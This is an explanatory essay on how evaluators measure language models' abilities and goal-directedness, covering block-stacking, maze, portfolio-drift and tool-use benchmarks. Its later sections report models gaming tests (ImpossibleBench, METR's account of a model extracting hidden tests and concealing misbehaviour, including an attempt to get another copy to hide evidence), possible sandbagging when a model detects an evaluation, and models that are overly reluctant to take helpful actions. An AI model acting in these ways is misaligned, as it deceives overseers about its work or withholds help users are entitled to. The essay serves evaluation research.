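Harding and Sharadin consider training so effective that no prompt could get the model to try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The conditional analysis then implies that it can still write hate speech, even though it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin are not sure whether "if the model tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false here, because their notion of trying is so thin.

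Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised this objection to the conditional analysis of human abilities in the 1960s. In Lehrer's example, as Kittle retells it, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets, to which he has a pathological aversion. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so it is true that if he tried to take one, he would succeed. But his aversion makes him unable to try, so he can't take one.

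Chisholm responded by adding the requirement that nothing causally guarantees that the person will not try. Kittle objects that this is too weak, using the example of Kasumi, who has a 0.01% chance of receiving a phone call at 1:05 to tell her that she has won a car. She would only have to confirm a few details to claim it, but the call doesn't come. Nothing had ruled out the call beforehand, and if she had tried to claim the car, she would have got it. But claiming the car was never in her power, because the mere possibility that she would try did not make her able to try.

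Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan proposed another repair in 2017. On their account, a person can do something if there is a "practically available" action such that, if they tried that action, they would do the thing. An action is typically available if the person could reasonably decide on it, given the goal. If Larry is so phobic that he can't consider taking a sweet, then taking one is not available to him, and the account correctly implies that he can't take one.

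Kittle replies that Larry may not know about his phobia, so he could consider whether to take a sweet, decide to take one, and still be unable to try. Kittle also argues that the repair is circular. On the most plausible accounts of this kind, trying to do something is simply acting, under another description, so explaining what it is to be able to try means explaining what it is to be able to act, which was the original question. If the extra requirement gets this wrong, cases like Larry's are counterexamples again, and if it gets it right, it could serve as the whole analysis without the conditional.

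A further objection is that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction, although it cannot decide in favour of anything. This matters for language models because they may not decide in favour of anything either. Harding and Sharadin mention the 2017 repair as an option but interpret availability differently. For them, an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it.

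This version avoids the problem of the unrecognised phobia because it does not involve deliberation. It is also less clearly circular, since a probability of producing certain text is not an ability. But it needs a threshold above zero, since even UNIFORM, which outputs random tokens, has some chance of producing any text. The probability also depends on the prompt, and someone may later find a prompt that raises it.

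A tester can report an upper limit on how often a model attempts a task, for the prompts they tried. If a model makes no attempt at a harmful task in 3,000 independent runs, its rate of attempts under those conditions is probably below 0.1%. If a product received a million such requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 attempts a day.

### Using only part of an ability

The protocol sorts outputs into attempts and non-attempts, which leaves no room for a half-hearted attempt. If a model does a task carelessly, its output may still change in all the right ways, so step 4 keeps it and step 5 counts its failure as a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that can register such cases. They define a model's goal-directedness as its propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to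 achieve a given goal. In slightly simplified notation, it is

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average result on the task, and R_random is the average result of acting at random. R_full is the best average result that an agent with the model's level of the relevant capabilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the testers had underestimated what the model can do.

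To estimate R_full, Everitt and colleagues break each task into subtasks and test the model on every subtask separately. All the tasks involve stacking blocks in an environment that the model reads about and acts on through text:

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest tower it can from two blocks of unknown height | Estimate a block's height |
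| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible, and state the answer | List possible arrangements; work out their heights; pick the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers, despite random disturbances and distractions | The three above, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same with blocks of unknown height | All five |

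The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading contains a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. In Plan and Execute, each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the status updates have a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

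For Information Gathering, Everitt and colleagues first record the model's errors when it estimates the height of a single block. In a simulation, they then add one of these errors to the true height of each block in the full task and pick the two blocks that appear tallest. R_full is the average true height of the resulting towers over 10,000 repetitions.

In an invented example with five blocks, a tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm, and the tallest possible two-block tower is about 17.5 cm. Suppose a model could average 17.3 cm despite its measuring errors, but its towers average 16.4 cm. Its score is (16.4 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.61. The formula uses 17.3 cm rather than 17.5 cm because the model does not measure well enough to reach 17.5 cm.

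In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They used three, four and five blocks, and ran 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. These two appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small to be sure of.

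Often the models took too few measurements. Every model measured each block significantly less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three of the readings were above 10 cm, the maximum block height. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them, and built towers that were not the best possible.

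A model's score can also differ from how well it does the task. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well as they had when building was the only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was their only task, but did no better than the others on the larger task.

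A longer task also produces a longer text, which can itself make a model less accurate. To check this, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so text length does not fully explain their worse performance there.

They also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. According to the paper, even with encouragement the model did far worse than it would have if it had fully used its capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which the same model came close to full use on average.

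The measure works only if models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks. If a model is careless on the subtasks too, testers will underestimate its capabilities and its score will be too high. A model that deliberately underperforms on every test will appear less able than it is, and testers cannot detect this from scores like these.

Everitt and colleagues left out runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened rarely with the larger and newer models but occasionally with the smaller ones, so the smaller models' scores may exclude some of their worst failures.

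A tester cannot tell from a low score alone why a model held back. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring every block many times. A model that stops early may therefore be pursuing speed as well as the stated goal, and giving up some accuracy to finish sooner. A tester could investigate this by changing what the prompt says about time.

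### Reluctance to act

Some tasks require a model to decide whether to act at all, and a model can get this wrong because it cannot tell when action is needed or because it is too reluctant or too eager to act. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must either call a software tool or choose another reply, such as asking for missing information. Gemma-2-9b, from Google, and Phi-3.5-mini, from Microsoft, have nearly the same balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on the cases that need a call and on those that don't. The published accuracies and criteria imply roughly the following rates:

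| Model | Balanced accuracy | Calls the tool when it should | Calls the tool when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.65 | 40% | 10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.64 | 86% | 58% |

The two models are about equally good at separating cases that need a call from cases that don't. But Gemma misses most of the calls it should make, while Phi makes a call in more than half of the cases where it shouldn't. Gemma would need to act more often and Phi less often, which their accuracies don't show.

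A criterion from one benchmark is hard to compare with a criterion from another, because it depends on the mix of examples. Dong and colleagues therefore built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 yes-or-no questions with a common scale of evidence. Each question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether it would be wise to use a certain tool to bring it back to normal. If v is how far the situation is from normal and e is the effect of the tool, the evidence for using the tool is

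ΔU = |v| − |v + e|

This is how much closer to normal the tool would bring the situation. The right answer is "yes" if ΔU is above zero and "no" otherwise. Language models helped to classify the tools, but this rule computes every answer. In the following example, a humidifier adds two steps of moisture and an industrial dehumidifier removes three:

| State of the room | Humidifier (+2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) |
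|---|---|---|
| Very dry (−2) | ΔU = +2, yes | ΔU = −3, no |
| Dangerously wet (+3) | ΔU = −2, no | ΔU = +3, yes |

The two questions about each tool differ only in the state of the room, which changes the right answer. A model therefore has to take the state into account as well as know what a humidifier does. Using both questions also helps to distinguish two kinds of model that answer "yes" each time. A model that ignores the state gives "yes" about the same score for both questions, while one that is only biased towards "yes" still gives it a higher score when the tool would help.

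Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to how often each one answered "yes" as ΔU increased:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope, a, measures how strongly the model's answers follow the evidence, and corresponds to discriminability. The criterion, τ, is the value of ΔU at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. It is positive for a model that is reluctant to answer "yes".

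Among the models run without written reasoning, 21 had a criterion that could be estimated well, and 18 of these were reluctant. The median rate of "yes" answers was 47% for helpful actions and 15% for harmful ones, so a typical model distinguished the two to some extent but still turned down about half of the helpful actions. The slope increased with size within most model families, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

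A model may also appear reluctant because it favours the word "no". To check this, the researchers reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for "no" explained nearly all of the apparent reluctance. The other twelve remained reluctant.

Even if a model is really reluctant on these questions, it may not be reluctant on other tasks. Across 18 models, the criterion on FLIPACT had almost no correlation with the criterion on When2Call (−0.01), although the slope on FLIPACT correlated fairly well with discriminability on When2Call (0.67). A tester who wants to know whether a model is reluctant to call tools therefore has to measure this on tool calls.

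Dong and colleagues then used further training to change four models' readiness to act. This did not significantly change the slope, and accuracy rose by one to five percentage points on questions the models had not seen. Training the same four models on the right answers instead raised the slope and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points, though the gain did not carry over to other benchmarks. All four had started out reluctant to act, but most of the errors that training could remove came from their failure to tell when a tool would help.

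## Testing agents that act over many steps

An *agent* built on a language model takes an action, receives a description of the result and acts again, sometimes for hundreds of steps, whereas a model answering a sum produces one output and stops. The agent's task might be to get through a maze, manage a share portfolio or fix a program.

When a task takes many steps, the query includes the state of the environment as well as the goal. A tester can therefore reword the prompt, move a wall or swap the shares on offer, even halfway through a run. This allows a test of persistence, one of Nagel's two marks of a goal.

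Runs of a long task are harder to compare, because each action changes the input to the next. Two runs that differ in one early move may have little in common afterwards, even if the agent pursued the same goal in both. A better method is to check whether each action makes sense from the position the agent had reached.

### Finding the way through a maze

Arghal and colleagues used this method in their maze experiment. They drew each maze as a square grid of symbols in which each cell was exactly one token. They gave GPT-OSS-20B the whole maze, and it chose one move at a time: up, down, left or right. The grids measured 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and had six levels of wall density, from an open floor to a maze with no loops. There were ten mazes for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ten runs in each maze, or 3,000 runs in all.

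A search algorithm found the shortest paths, and a move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest path from the model's current square. Suppose the shortest path is 12 moves and the model takes one step away from the goal, then follows a shortest path from there. It makes 14 moves, 13 of them correct, so its accuracy is 93%. Runs could last at most one and a half times the length of the shortest path, because the model sometimes got stuck moving back and forth.

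Average accuracy fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest. It was 100% on open floors and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Even 66.6% is far above chance, since a maze without loops has only one correct move at each point, and a model moving at random would make that move a quarter of the time.

The fall in accuracy could still mean that the model was less able to find its way in hard mazes or that it looked for the goal less consistently. Arghal and colleagues left out mazes with hidden squares because this ambiguity was worse there. In early trials, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes, except that it didn't run into walls.

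They tested invariance with four changes that leave a maze equally difficult: rotating it, reflecting it, transposing it (turning its rows into columns), and swapping the start with the goal. The correct moves change, but a model that is looking for the goal should do equally well. A model that tended to head down and to the right would do worse when the start and goal were swapped. Comparing accuracy makes more sense than comparing moves, because many mazes have several shortest paths and the model may take a different one each time.

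None of the changes made a statistically significant difference. The p-values ranged from 0.31 to 0.95 for the success rate and from 0.18 to 0.84 for accuracy. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as significant. Arghal and colleagues conclude that incidental features of the mazes did not drive the model's behaviour.

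That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. Suppose the effect of rotation on the success rate varied between mazes with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 300 pairs of mazes, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points either way, so the experiment could easily miss a real fall of one or two points. The measured effects were small, but an equivalence test, like the one in the law school experiment, would have shown how large a difference the data could rule out. The averages also combine easy and hard mazes, so they could hide a bias that appears only in the hard ones.

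Some rival strategies would still pass all four tests. A person can get through a maze without loops by keeping one hand on the wall, and this works just as well if someone rotates the maze. The comparison with the shortest path counts against this rival, since a wall-follower wastes many moves in dead ends.

### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues also put objects in the mazes. In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door on the way to the goal. It succeeded in every run. They then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%. Of the moves it made that were not on a shortest path, 75% were towards the key.

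The 75% is weaker evidence of attraction to the key than it appears. Accuracy in these runs was 97.2%, so only about 2% of all moves were detours towards the key, and some of those would have happened by accident. On an open floor, about half of all possible steps bring the agent closer to any given object, so the 75% should be compared with a figure nearer 50% than zero. A control maze with no key would have given a proper baseline.

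They suggest that the model associates keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, and does not always suppress this association in favour of the stated goal. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which included a long passage on how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent needs the key before it can open a door. A tester could separate these explanations by cutting that passage, or by keeping it and replacing the key with an object that has no role in games.

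A third kind of maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. "Reach the goal in as few steps as possible" does not explain this preference, because it is compatible with either route. The model's success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% in matching mazes without it, but a difference of about four percentage points could be chance.

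### How well a goal predicts the actions

Measuring accuracy requires a list of correct moves, which many tasks don't have. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, 2024) propose a more general measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. They express the supposed goal as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, and calculate how much better this function predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

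If they predicted that the agent would always take the best action, a single mistake would refute the prediction. They therefore consider agents at every level of competence. For one decision, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β U(d′, s))

Here U(d, s) is the average utility that follows from the action. The formula is the same softmax that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/T. When β is 0, the predicted agent acts at random, and as β increases, it picks the best action more reliably. When there are several decisions in a row, the calculation must also account for later choices.

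The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

MEG_U = max_β E[ Σ_t ( log π_β(d_t | s_t) − log(1/n_t) ) ]

E is the average over what the agent does, and n_t is the number of actions available at step t. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts each action, and the second measures how well random choice predicts it. The tester uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions.

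Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting that the mouse chooses at random gives log ½, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

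The same formula can compare two possible goals. These are the scores of five mice for "get the cheese" and for "end up on the right":

| Behaviour | Get the cheese | End up on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a direction at random | 0 | 0 |
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 | 0.69 |

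The last mouse gets the cheese half the time, but the cheese's position does not help to predict where the mouse goes. If the cheese had always been on the right, this mouse would have scored 0.69 for both goals. Moving the cheese is therefore a relevant change in the same sense as replacing 23 with 24.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the result is to have been an accident, and they point out that a tester could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

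MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour provides, so it can be higher when an agent makes more decisions. A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 60% of the time scores 0.02 for one decision but 2.0 over 100 separate decisions, well above the 0.69 of a mouse that makes one perfect choice. Comparing agents' scores on tasks of different lengths could therefore be misleading.

Easy tasks provide less evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. MacDermott and colleagues had simple programs, not language models, cross a small grid beside a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the best possible strategy got a lower score for pursuing that goal, because more strategies would have done well. They also used a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The score for that function stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest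 goal squares, and "reach these particular squares" predicted its moves better than "reach any goal square".

This search for a goal has to be restricted, because if the utility function can be about the actions themselves, any agent with fixed habits gets a perfect score for wanting to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that, for this reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. The tester has to choose outcomes outside the output, such as the position of the cheese or the state of a file, and may choose the wrong ones. The method also requires running other strategies in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical if the environment is large.

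### Objections to measuring goals

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score measures an objective property of the agent. Several of its objections use altered versions of the mouse example. In one there is no cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese is indistinguishable from a mouse wandering at random. In another a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

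MEG gives a score of 0 if the agent's actions cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that in a maze without cheese 0 is also the highest possible score, so every behaviour there counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, the score means only that a tester cannot distinguish the two mice by their behaviour in the empty maze. As with the salmon whose stream had dried up, the tester can consider what the agent would do elsewhere, for example by putting cheese in the next maze.

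Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each description adds a condition to another, and one could keep adding conditions without end.

Many of these descriptions name rival tasks that a tester can tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, which someone could test. No finite set of trials will answer every such question, just as no finite set of sums can rule out that a person's rule for adding makes an exception for 7,413. But a tester usually needs to answer only the questions that matter for how the agent will be used. An owner who wants a coding agent to repair a program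 cares whether it would also delete someone else's files, but may not care which correct repair it prefers.

They also put two mice in the same maze. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to reason about it in turn. The computation needed to find the best strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester can avoid this by programming the other mouse to follow a fixed rule, but the result then applies only to partners that follow that rule. This is a serious limitation for agents that negotiate with people or work with other agents.

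Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. Harding and Sharadin could accept much of this, since their own definition depends on which explanation is best. The scores are still not arbitrary. Two testers who use the same maze and utility function should get the same result, and "it wants the cheese" remains a bad description of the mouse that always goes right. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

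As an alternative, they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations for features such as persistence, without first defining a goal. But persistence means continuing towards something, so an observer who records that an agent persisted after a setback already has some idea of what it was trying to reach.

### Drifting away from a goal

An agent on a long job may begin with the right goal and later abandon it, whereas the mouse has the same goal throughout. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift*. They told models to act as portfolio manager at a fictional firm and to either maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the firm invested in. Some shares suited the first goal and the rest suited the second, so buying the wrong kind was a measurable departure from the instructions.

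In one experiment, an agent received messages over 30 simulated quarters that pressured it to change course. An agent with the emissions goal, for example, might receive complaints from pension funds about poor returns. None of the messages directly told the agent to change its goal. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to the right group, compared with a run without the messages. If an agent invested 80% of its budget correctly without the messages and 60% with them, its score was 0.2.

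All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. These scores are partly a matter of interpretation, because a human manager might also give the clients' concerns some weight. Drift fell significantly in every case when the prompt called profits the "one and only goal" and told the model to ignore emissions completely, or gave the reverse instruction.

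A low score in this experiment is also ambiguous. An agent that buys the right shares in the first quarter and then copies its own earlier trades will show no drift, whether or not it is still pursuing the goal. To distinguish copying from pursuing the goal, Arike and colleagues told the agents to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to cutting emissions. An agent that only copied its earlier trades would continue the old pattern after the instructions required a change.

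Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the switch reliably. In 240 such runs, its purchases never scored above zero for drift, even after it had pursued profits for 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the drift occurred because so much text followed the original instruction. Most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated to the same length, which suggests that the amount of text was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of these responses. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were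 not statistically significant.

Newer models do better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. With a more explicit prompt, all seven kept to the profit goal under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues calculated the drift from the portfolio at each step:

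drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

A is the money in shares that suit the goal, M is the money in shares that do not, and B is the total budget. A portfolio with 70% in suitable shares and 30% in unsuitable ones has a drift of 0.3. Since drift depends only on the current portfolio, an agent can bring it back to zero by correcting its mistakes.

One experiment with this setup tested whether a model could recover from another model's drift. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted, and another model then took over with the whole record in its input. The goal in the prompt was unchanged, so an agent pursuing it should have sold the wrong shares. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini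 recovered consistently. All the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so another record might have given different results.

After a longer simulation in which the goal changed, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use their entire budget, including the shares they already held. But the models' purchases did respond to the new goal, so their behaviour is better described as an incomplete attempt than as no attempt. The prompt's wording also affected the results. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when the prompt explicitly required agents to use existing holdings, and struggled when that requirement was left out.

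In another experiment, a user message contradicted the system prompt by telling the agent to minimise emissions. The GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. An agent that obeys the more recent instruction has not lost its goal, although it may end up with the same portfolio as an agent that has.

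Menon and colleagues repeated the takeover test with a hospital queue in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. They measured drift as the fraction of possible ordering mistakes in the queue. With two insured and two uninsured patients there are four possible mistakes, so one uninsured patient directly ahead of one insured patient gives a drift of 0.25. Most models recovered much better than they had with the share portfolio. Sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio, but the models may also have had views about who should see a doctor first, so some of the changes in the queue could have come from disagreeing with the goal rather than losing track of it.

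### Passing the tests instead of doing the task

Coding agents have a particularly tempting rival task, which is to make the tests pass rather than write the program the specification describes. Developers usually check an agent's program by running tests, which feed it chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. As long as the tests are right, both tasks call for the same output.

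*ImpossibleBench* (2025) separates these tasks by making the tests contradict the written specification. Suppose the specification is for a program that adds two numbers, but a test requires the answer to 23 + 34 to be 58. A program that adds correctly will fail, so to pass, an agent has to write an exception for these two numbers, alter the test, or get around it another way. A pass therefore shows that the agent followed the test rather than the specification, and is very unlikely to happen by luck.

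*ImpossibleBench* reports that frontier models frequently cheated on such tasks, and that stronger models generally cheated more often. Stronger models are not necessarily more inclined to cheat, since getting around a test takes skill and a weaker model may try and fail. The pass rate is therefore a lower limit on how often models try to cheat, and a failed run does not show that the agent was following the specification.

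Whether a pass counts as cheating also depends on the instructions. A programmer who finds that a test contradicts the specification might assume that the test reflects what the client now wants. The tester should therefore tell the agent which one takes priority, and record whether the agent reports the contradiction. An agent that stops and explains why no program can both follow the specification and pass the test has understood the task better than one that submits a program without comment.

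### When cheating hides ability

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do, as in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

A tester could use a contradiction like those in *ImpossibleBench* to help detect whether a model copied its answer from the hidden file. If the tester put a wrong answer in the file, a model that copied it would reproduce that particular mistake, which a model that worked on the problem would have no reason to make.

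These are the three estimates of the model's time horizon mentioned earlier, with their confidence intervals:

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable |

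According to Transformer, the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR instead judged the model's ability from OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that it was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

Treating runs in which the agent cheated as missing data is closest to Harding and Sharadin's protocol. But the remaining runs may not represent the full set, just as the 40 sums a model attempts out of 1,000 may not represent all of them.

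All three estimates also depend on METR's ability to detect cheating, because a run in which the model cheats without being caught counts as an honest success. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had reported an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A lower rate of detected cheating in a future model could therefore mean that it cheats less or that it hides cheating better.

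To get a better estimate, a tester could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, or change the instructions, since METR thinks the exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. Harding and Sharadin's definition allows the tester to change the conditions in these ways. If the model then made an honest attempt at every task, there would be no cheating runs to classify, and all three scoring rules would give the same estimate.

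## What behaviour leaves undecided and what internal evidence adds

A tester can vary the inputs carefully, score the answers fairly and rule out every rival task on the list, and still doubt what a model was doing. Trying more inputs reduces some of these doubts, but others would remain even if the tester knew the model's answer to every possible input. If the model's weights are available, researchers can read and alter the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer, which gives them evidence on some questions that behaviour cannot settle.

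### Sums that nobody has tried

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke described "quus", an operation that agrees with addition on small numbers:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

In an example from Kripke, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that she has always used "plus" to mean quus, a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so she should have answered 5. All her earlier answers fit both rules, and Kripke asked what fact about her could prove the sceptic wrong.

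More testing helps with the part of this puzzle that is about untested sums, like the earlier exception for 7,413. If a model outputs 125 for 68 + 57, any exception must involve a different sum, and testing a large random sample of the sums that a product receives can show that exceptions are rare.

Kripke also argued that answers alone cannot distinguish a mistake from the correct use of a different rule. Suppose a model drops a carry whenever the numbers have more than 12 digits. A tester who knew all its answers could say that it adds but makes mistakes in long sums, or that it perfectly follows a rule in which carrying stops at 12 digits. Both descriptions predict the same answers, so testing more sums would not show which is right.

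Evidence from inside the network might favour describing it as adding with a fault, for example if it computed the right digit and then lost it. Kripke's sceptic could still ask why this is a fault in an adding mechanism and not the normal working of a different one. Testers can usually leave that question open, because they set the standard of success themselves. A user who wants a sum will count a dropped carry as an error either way.

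### A table with every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and outputs the next line. The machine would seem intelligent in any conversation of that length, but Block argued that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

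A lookup table for adding two-digit numbers would need only 8,100 entries. Its answers would change whenever the sum changed and stay the same whenever the tester reworded the question. Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two tasks that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Their examples are "genuine" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words tend to occur together.

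For many purposes, it does not matter whether a system works out its answers or looks them up. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a complete table of sums can add, just as Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase. The difference matters if the task specifies a method, such as working out the sum instead of recalling it. Harding and Sharadin allow for such tasks, because a success condition can apply to a model's internal states as well as to its output. More behavioural testing would not show which method the system used, since the tester already knows every answer it gives.

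Sometimes a crude fact about a model's internals is enough to settle what behaviour leaves undecided. A lookup table of sums for every pair of twelve-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10²³ entries, while GPT-OSS-20B, the model in the maze experiment, has roughly 20 billion weights. If a model of that size gets such sums right consistently, it cannot be looking them all up.

### From the test to real use

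A tester usually wants to know how a model behaves in settings other than the one tested. The most worrying possibility is that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. This does not require a mind, since software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test and fully reduced emissions only then. A language model might detect a test from an unusually tidy prompt or an obviously invented company.

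One rival task is "do the intended task if this looks like a test, and otherwise do something else", which produces the same behaviour as the intended task on every test. It is more plausible than a task with an exception for 7,413, because a model's training could favour it. Arghal and colleagues cite research on models that underperformed in evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight, but describe the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal.

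Testers can reduce this problem by taking inputs from real use. They can also add or remove cues that suggest a test and check whether the behaviour changes. But they can only vary the cues they have thought of, and the model may respond to others.

Even an agent that hides nothing can be hard to predict in a new setting. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on what an observer can infer about an agent's choices there. They make several assumptions:

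- The agent acts on a *world model*, a set of beliefs about what causes what.
- The world model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the agent.
- The agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its world model.
- The observer can see how much utility each outcome has.

Their main example is an agent that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

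| Type | Blood pressure | Does well on A | Does well on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the agent prescribes B. Suppose everyone also takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients would respond at that level, so the agent may believe anything about them.

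At one extreme, the agent believes that they would all do well on A and badly on B, so it expects A to work for 80% of patients and B for 40%. At the other extreme, it believes the reverse, and expects A to work for 20% and B for 100%. Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the agent will choose.

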